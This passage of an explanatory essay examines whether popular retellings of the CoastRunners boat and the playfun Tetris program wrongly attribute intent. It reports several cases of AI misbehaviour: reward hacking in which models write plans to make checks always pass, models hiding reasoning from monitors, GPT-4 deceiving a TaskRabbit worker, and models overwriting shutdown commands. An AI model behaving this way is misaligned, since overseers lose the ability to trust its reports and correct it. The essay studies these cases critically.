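*U*(π) ≤ *U*(π′, with *Y* as it would be under π),

and no smaller part of *Y* is enough to make this true. In words, credit the alternative with the outcomes in *Y*. If the alternative is then at least as good, those outcomes were the reason for preferring π. The requirement that *Y* be as small as possible keeps side effects out. Ward and colleagues' full version uses expected utility, and it allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances but not in others.

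The test for the boat compares only two policies, circling and racing. In the invented totals from the earlier example, circling earns 300 points, with no points lost for burning, and racing earns 153. These points serve as the agent's utility. An outcome of circling counts as intended if crediting it to the racing boat raises that boat's total to at least 300. The table shows this calculation for two versions of the game. In one, fire has no effect on points. In the other, the game returns burnt boats to the targets, and all the points in the lagoon come from these returns.

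| Credited to the racing boat | Total if fire has no effect on points | Total if all lagoon points come from fire |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 153 | 153 |
| The fire | 153 | 453 |
| The lagoon points | 453 | 453 |

If the fire has no effect on points, the agent intends to get the lagoon points but does not intend the fire. Crediting the racing boat with the lagoon points gives 453 with or without the fire, so the points are enough on their own. The fire is still only a side effect if it carries a penalty of 50 points, because circling is then worth 250 and racing with the fire is worth 103.

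Suppose all the lagoon points come from the fire. If the racing boat is credited with the fire, it then gets those points too. In that case the fire is a means to the points, and the agent intends it. Clark's later wording, in which the boat set itself on fire so that it could hit the barrel again, describes a game more like this one.

The definition also handles outcomes that matter only in combination. Suppose each of the three targets contributes 100 of the 300 points. Crediting the racing boat with one target gives it 253 points, which is still below 300, but crediting it with two gives it 353. Any two targets therefore form a smallest sufficient set. Each target belongs to such a pair, so the agent intends to hit all three, even though no single target would be reason enough to circle.

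The result depends on how the modeller divides up the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley heading for five people. Someone pulls a lever that sends it onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops. If the modeller treats hitting the man and his death as separate events, the person at the lever intended to hit him but not to kill him. If the modeller treats them as one event, the person intended his death.

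A modeller who treats "turned hard and caught fire" as a single event will conclude that the agent intended the fire as well as the turn, because the turn brought the CoastRunners boat back to the targets. If the modeller treats them as separate events, only the turn counts as intended.

A larger difficulty is that these definitions depend on the agent's own utility and its own model of cause and effect. In the example, points stood in for the utility. OpenAI trained the agent on points, but that does not show that the finished agent contained a measure of points or expected its turns to produce them.

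Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based only on behaviour, under which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome makes the agent change its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always finds the best policy when its environment changes and switches policies only when the new one has strictly higher utility. There is little reason to think the boat's agent was that adaptable.

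They also show how the behavioural definition can go wrong. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive in English, which may have caused the refusal. Deleting the flames from a trained boat's screen would also be misleading, because it would change more than the outcome under test.

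### Why playfun has the stronger claim

The evidence supports using words of intent for Playfun, a search program from 2013, more than for the boat's agent, which was probably a deep neural network. The formal definition requires alternatives, a way to work out their consequences and a number that ranks them. Playfun's candidate moves were the alternatives, the emulator worked out their consequences, and the objective function ranked them.

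In the earlier example with invented Tetris scores, when one landing was left before the end, pausing scored 6 and dropping the piece scored 0. If the game could not end, dropping the piece would score 12, as it did when the stack was low. By the definition, then, playfun intended to avoid the end of the game, at least as far ahead as it looked.

"Playfun paused because the alternatives looked worse" is close to a literal description, because Playfun's rule was to play the candidate with the highest score. Ties aside, the sentence is true whatever made the other candidates score lower. A reteller who adds that they scored lower because the game was about to end is making a further claim, which is likely true but not confirmed by Murphy's paper.

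"The boat burned in order to score" has much less support than "the boat circled in order to score." OpenAI did not report that fire helped the score, or that the agent compared burning with anything else, whereas training reinforced circling for the points it earned. That explains how the policy developed, but the agent need not have considered points on any particular lap. Similarly, a person who locks the front door out of habit may not think of burglars each time, even though there is a good reason for the habit.

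Some trained agents estimate future reward or plan ahead, and the boat's agent may have done so. If OpenAI had reported that it did, the comparison with playfun would be closer.

### The case against "reasoned"

Someone might argue that playfun did reason, because it compared its options by where each one led and acted on the best, which is much of what people do when they decide what to do next. Few people object when a chess commentator says that a computer saw a threat coming.

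But playfun had no concept of losing. It compared bytes without connecting any of them to a full board or a final defeat. Dennett's point about the thermostat applies here too, since the same code played Pac-Man and coloured in dinosaurs, with no change to reflect that people can lose at Pac-Man but not at colouring.

Playfun made no inferences about Tetris. It found out what would happen if a piece dropped by dropping the piece in the emulator and then reading the memory, which is closer to trying something than to working it out. Each result applied only to one sequence of button presses from one position. Playfun never combined these results into a general claim, such as that Tetris can't be won or that a paused game can't be lost.

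"The only winning move is not to play" is a claim about every possible move and about the game as a whole, and playfun had no way to store such a conclusion or use it later. When a chess commentator says a program "saw" a move, listeners usually know that the word is shorthand for this kind of search. But saying playfun "reasoned that it couldn't win" adds a thought that its search did not contain.

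### What written plans can add

The written reasoning of recent language models can provide stronger evidence of intent. Rogero quotes notes that OpenAI models wrote during training on programming tasks. One model proposed to "circumvent verify to always return true", so that a check would pass whether or not the work was correct. Another wrote that the tests checked only a certain result, worked out how to skip the real computation and ended with "Let's hack." In both cases, the model identified the test and described a way around it before acting.

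Rogero also reproduces figures from a June 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended. These figures make it harder to argue that the models didn't know what the designer wanted. Nobody could give the boat such an instruction, so its circling can't show whether it would have ignored one.

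*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) treats two kinds of evidence as signs of deliberate cheating in language models. One is written reasoning in which a model acknowledges the rules before breaking them and dismisses legitimate alternatives. The other is that a model that has used a hack once almost always uses it again. Repetition alone is weak evidence, as the boat shows. Its repeated circling of the lagoon was certainly not accidental, but training on points explains it without any deliberate decision to cheat.

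Written reasoning is stronger evidence, but it is not always available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which the agent had taken one. Another model read the agents' text and judged that in 404 runs, or 59 percent, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In the other 277, the agent did neither in writing, but it may still have noticed what it was doing.

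The written reasoning can also be misleading. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) covers cases in which a model exploits a loophole while writing plausible but made-up reasoning that hides it. Rogero reports that when developers include a monitor of the written reasoning in the training signal, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep hacking.

Written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models received clues. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. A written plan is therefore good evidence of intent if the exploit was complicated enough to need planning, but weaker evidence if the model could have found the exploit without writing anything down.

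### Verbs graded by the evidence they need

Some verbs only describe what happened, while others also make a claim about what produced it. "Chose" is the hardest to judge. It can mean only that a program scored several options and took the best one, as playfun did. But many readers will take it to mean that the program was aware of the options, so a writer who uses it should explain the scoring nearby. OpenAI's word "timing" needs more evidence than it seems to, because a loop can match the targets' schedule by luck and then become fixed through training.

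The table runs roughly from the safest wording to the least supported.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | The boat | The Tetris program |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Circled", "caught fire", "left the game paused" | A report of what happened | Yes | Yes |
| "Learned to" | Training made the behaviour more likely | Yes, for circling | No, for pausing |
| "Compared", "selected" | The program scored alternatives before acting | Not reported | Yes |
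| "Chose" | As for "selected", with an explanation of the scoring | Not reported | Yes |
| "Timed its turns" | The turns would shift if the targets reappeared at a different rate | Plausible but untested | Does not apply |
| "In order to", "so that" | The behaviour would change if it no longer affected the outcome | Reasonable for circling and points, not for burning and points | Reasonable for avoiding a drop in its measure within seconds, not for never losing |
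| "Wanted", "tried to" | The goal predicts behaviour in new situations | Untested for points, no evidence for fire | Fits several games for raising its numbers, fails for survival |
| "Was willing to", "accepted" | The program registered a cost and went ahead anyway | No evidence | No evidence |
| "Decided to burn", "decided never to lose" | The program compared options that differed in this outcome, and the difference settled the matter | No evidence | No, because it looked only seconds ahead |
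| "Reasoned", "realised", "concluded" | The program formed a general claim about the game, and the claim affected what it did | No evidence | No, because the search formed no such claim |

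## Why retellers add intent, and whether it matters

Clark described the boat as willing to burn, and Kotaku described the Tetris program as wanting never to lose. The original reports don't support either description. Psychologists have long studied how readily people see purpose in what they watch or read about. None of them studied the boat or the Tetris story, so their experiments can suggest why people easily add intent but can't show why any particular writer did.

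### Shapes that seem to fight

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. In their first experiment, 34 students watched it twice and wrote down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely as geometry, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story. One wrote of a man too angry and frustrated to open his own door.

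Nobody had told these students to look for characters. In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and 34 of them explained that the large triangle broke the house because it was angry that the others had escaped. The first result is more useful here because nobody tells people watching OpenAI's recording of the boat to look for characters either. A small boat that turns, hits things, burns and comes back looks as if someone is steering it for a reason.

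But Heider and Simmel staged their film, moving the cardboard shapes by hand between exposures, and they describe the scenes as fights and chases. The students may have been noticing a plot that was really there, whereas nobody staged the boat's route. The film is also a poor guide to the Tetris story, because nothing on a paused screen appears to chase or flee.

The experiment has also been retold inaccurately. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* first says that most of the 34 students saw animate characters, then reports that 32 described people and two described birds. Those figures account for all 34 students and leave out the one who saw mainly shapes.

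### Bad side effects

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, describes a case closer to the fire. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. In one version, the chairman hears that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

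The other version replaced "harm" with "help", and 77 percent of its readers said that the chairman had not helped the environment intentionally. He wants only the money in both versions, so the difference must come from whether the side effect is bad or good. Knobe found the same pattern in a study of 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who wants to take a hill and doesn't care whether his order puts his soldiers in danger or saves them.

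The boat story resembles the version with harm, since an agent collects points and something bad happens along the way. If readers judge programs as they judge chairmen, they should be more likely to call a fire deliberate than a harmless splash produced by the same turns. Nobody seems to have tested this with programs. An important difference is that the chairman knew about the harm in advance, whereas there is no evidence that the boat's agent did.

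Knobe's result also explains only part of what Clark said. People can say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without thinking that he did it to make money. Clark said that the boat set itself on fire "so it could" run over the barrel again, which describes a side effect as a means.

### Purpose as the default

In *It's no accident* (2008), Rosset asked people whether ambiguous sentences, such as "He set the house on fire", were better read as describing an accident or a deliberate act. Those who had to answer quickly chose the deliberate reading more often. In another study, people described such actions in their own words and tended to supply a purpose even for typical accidents such as breaking a vase. Rosset concluded that people assume intention by default and need extra thought to override it.

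Later researchers have questioned this account. In *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012), people under time pressure were no more likely to judge acts deliberate, and they were faster and more consistent when judging acts unintentional. In *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore, 2024), people in two experiments judged ambiguous actions while holding information in memory. If it takes extra thought to see an action as accidental, the memory task should have led people to judge more actions deliberate, but it had no effect.

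Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, suggested that whether people see a behaviour as intentional depends on how a writer describes it. Across five studies, people judged concrete, low-level behaviours intentional whatever they learned about the person's state of mind. In the Tetris case, "paused the game" is a concrete description, and people nearly always pause games on purpose, so even an accurate report may lead readers to look for a motive.

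A default towards purpose is less useful for explaining the boat story, because OpenAI's "catching on fire" already sounds accidental. It would better explain how an audience understands "set itself on fire" than how Clark came to say it. Also, all of Rosset's published examples concern people, who often do have purposes.

### Passing a story on

In a transmission-chain experiment, one person reads a text and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar used this method in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (2006) and found that gossip about people's relationships survived more fully and accurately than comparable material about one person's behaviour or the physical environment. In a second experiment, accounts of ordinary social encounters survived as well as gossip did.

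Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran similar chains with ChatGPT in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. In five experiments using material from earlier human studies, the model favoured several kinds of content that people also favour, including social, negative and threatening information. This matters for retellings because writers now use such models to summarise articles and draft their own.

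These results could help explain why a fire stays in the story while the scoring details drop out. They don't show that people or models invent purposes, because both teams measured only which kinds of content survived. The boat story also involves no social relationships, so findings about gossip may not apply to it.

The known retellings don't fit a simple chain of copying either. The clearest case of copying changed OpenAI's "targets" to "powerups" but didn't give the program a wish. Clark, who added the strongest purpose, had helped write the original report and didn't need anyone else's account of it.

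### McDermott's test

Some of the purposeful language comes from AI research itself. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Phil Agre, who wrote that in practice AI aims to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary". Agre listed reasoning, planning and choosing among the words that researchers had redefined in formal terms. He did not think the researchers were trying to deceive anyone. But a journalist who reads "goal" or "strategy" in a technical report can't easily tell whether the word has its formal or everyday meaning.

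McDermott (1976) had complained about this habit two decades earlier in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he objected to researchers who label parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". Researchers who do this assume what they should be trying to show, and they may mislead themselves most of all. He suggested calling the main loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

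McDermott's test for programmers, replacing a suggestive name with a meaningless label, also works on sentences. "Training reinforced circling because circling raised the score" becomes "Training reinforced circling because circling raised G0034", which still explains the circling. "The boat was willing to burn" becomes "The boat had G0035, and it burned." This tells us only that the boat burned, because OpenAI described no part of the agent that G0035 could stand for.

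Murphy's remark that playfun "knows all the futures are bad" is better supported than "playfun realised that it couldn't win". The program computed a low G0034 for all the futures, but it computed no number for whether it could win.

### Where the blame goes

Critics can argue that adding intent shifts blame from the measure the designer chose to the machine's intentions. A reader who hears that a boat was willing to burn may look for a fault in the boat, although OpenAI blamed the reward function in its title.

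Knobe's figures give this some support. People who assigned more blame or praise also tended to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. But he suspected that the blame came first and shaped the judgement of intent. If so, people may call a fire deliberate because they already blame the boat, and calling it deliberate need not make anyone blame it more. Researchers still dispute what such judgements reveal. Quillien (2025), in *Intention judgments are not a reliable measure of intuitive preferences*, objected to a study that had used them to infer an unspoken preference for religious belief.

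Clark's speech is a difficult case for the critics. It attributes more purpose to the boat than any other version of the story, but Clark immediately compared the boat with a language model trained on a "confusing reward function", so his listeners heard about the faulty measure as well as the boat's intent. The objection applies better to Kotaku's account of Tetris, which replaces the measure with a wish never to lose. Given that motive, readers have little reason to ask which numbers in memory were still going up.

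A wrong explanation can also suggest a wrong repair. Someone who believes the boat accepted the fire in exchange for points might penalize fire more heavily, which in the earlier invented example only moved the boat to a more careful loop. Clark proposed no repair in his speech, so he didn't make this mistake, but a reader who tries to act on the story might.

With Tetris, the added motive is less misleading about how to fix the program. Removing the Start button would stop most of the pausing whether playfun dreaded losing or just compared numbers. The motive matters more for predicting what would happen next. A program determined never to lose should start playing carefully, but playfun would probably have kept stacking pieces badly until the game ended, because its measure hardly favored anything else.

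### Lessons from Washoe and Nim

The critics' other argument is about the field's credibility. McDermott began his essay by placing AI "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short account of the essay, Paine (2009) writes that it was meant to keep the field credible by ending habits of sloppy thinking, which McDermott admitted to sharing.

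*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) made a similar case about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but they did not work out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance.

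The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Terrace suggested that the animals had simply learned that a stream of signs brought treats sooner, which Summerfield and colleagues compare to reward hacking. Funding for the research collapsed after he published.

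As with Nim, the boat's behaviour could be explained by something like a mind, or by the fact that certain behaviour had tended to bring rewards. The reward explanation destroyed the claim that had made Nim famous. OpenAI explained the boat's circling this way from the start, and the circling is just as strange if the boat had no willingness to burn. A retelling that adds this willingness needlessly repeats the weakness of the ape research, because it credits the agent with intent when rewards are enough to explain what it did.

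Summerfield and colleagues also show how a more recent anecdote lost important details. In a widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not use the web. A reader who learns this may also doubt that the model lied, though the omitted facts don't disprove it.

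The boat story could lose a reader's trust in the same way. Someone who compares a retelling's "so it could" with OpenAI's "despite" might wrongly decide that the whole episode is exaggerated. The danger is probably greater with Tetris. A reader who looks for the program's conclusion that the only winning move is not to play will find a joke in the proceedings of a satirical conference, and might stop before reading how playfun worked. But Summerfield and colleagues did not measure how much trust readers lose through such discoveries, and the ape researchers lost their funding because their main claim failed, which is more serious than choosing the wrong verb.

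Summerfield and colleagues raise another problem that correcting the verbs would not solve. They compare a single odd result to one bad line call in tennis. A player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which. The reports of the boat and the pause show that such things can happen, but not how often, however carefully they are worded.

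### In defence of the shorthand

Writers who use purposeful language can reply that avoiding it makes a description harder to follow. Before listing the scenes of their film, Heider and Simmel warned that they would use a few "anthropomorphic" words because a purely geometrical account would be too complicated to follow. They then wrote that the triangles fight and that one wins. The one viewer who described the film in geometrical terms gave an accurate report that is almost impossible to picture.

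Brevity is a better excuse for adding intent to the Tetris story than to the boat story. "The boat circled for points and kept catching fire" is nine words, one fewer than "The boat kept setting itself on fire to get points." But "The program paused so that it would never lose" sounds complete, while the better explanation needs a clause about how a paused game probably still looked like progress, and perhaps another about why anything would still be rising during the pause.

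It is also unclear whether a purpose makes the story easier to remember. In Rosset's third study, people who had judged whether acts were intentional remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had judged the same sentences for pleasantness. Rosset took this as a sign that accidents require extra thought. The result doesn't support the idea that only purposeful acts are memorable, though it also doesn't show that accidents make better stories.

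Purposeful language can also help people predict behaviour, which by Dennett's standard is a good defence of "the boat wants points". "Willing to burn" adds no successful prediction to that. Much of the disagreement goes away once sentences that help predict behaviour are separated from those that don't. Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental terms are hard to avoid and sometimes reasonable, and they ask for care where the evidence doesn't support them.

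Mitchell considered the defence that such terms are only shorthand. She replied that the shorthand can mislead the public and shape how experts think about their own systems. Her examples include a lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, who said that it "thought it would win". The examples show that experts talk this way, but not that doing so changed what they believed. This particular phrase also had some basis, since AlphaGo computed an estimate of its chances of winning.

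Clark defends himself more directly by saying that the question of self-awareness is "not load-bearing at all" for his argument. He bases his fear and his policy ideas on systems doing complicated things that nobody can fully explain or predict, and he would keep both even if the apparent awareness were only an odd kind of role-play.

That answers an objection about consciousness, but the boat passage has a different problem. The claim that a machine did one thing "so it could" do another can be false even if the machine is a thermostat. Whether burning helped the boat reach the barrel depends on the game and the training, not on whether the boat felt anything.

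Without the false or unsupported part of the story, Clark's comparison between the boat and a language model with a confusing reward still holds, because it needs only a score that didn't track progress in the race. The corrected story gives much less support to his larger claim, that AI is a mysterious creature, because the circling is fairly easy to understand once a reader knows that the targets kept reappearing. Clark had other evidence for that claim, including signs of situational awareness in a newer model, so it doesn't depend on the boat alone.

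### With the added intent removed

The same test can be applied to the conclusions that a reader might draw from either story.

| Conclusion | Without the added intent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A high score can come apart from the task it was meant to measure | Survives | OpenAI reported that circling outscored a normal finish |
| An agent will knowingly damage itself to reach a goal | Falls | Nobody reported that the boat's agent registered the fire as damage |
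| Penalising the fire would make the boat race | Falls | The lagoon could still be worth more than the finish |
| A measure inferred from good play can favour stalling | Survives, with some doubt | Murphy's explanation fits, but he did not publish the scores |
| A program can recognise that a game is unwinnable | Falls | The conclusion was Murphy's joke |
| AI systems often behave like this | Unsupported either way | The reports describe isolated results |

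Even critics of mental language accept the first of these conclusions. Summerfield and colleagues list specification gaming among the reasons to take scheming seriously in principle, and they cite the DeepMind article that includes the boat. Their argument does not depend on the boat having been willing to catch fire.

Pausing Tetris did not keep playfun running. If the game had ended, the program would have carried on pressing buttons at whatever screen came next. Only Murphy could end the run, and nothing in the program's measure referred to him. Even so, the most tempting conclusion from the story may be that programs try to preserve themselves. Summerfield and colleagues describe tests in which language models, told to shut down partway through a task, sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, and a writer could easily present playfun as an early ancestor of those models.
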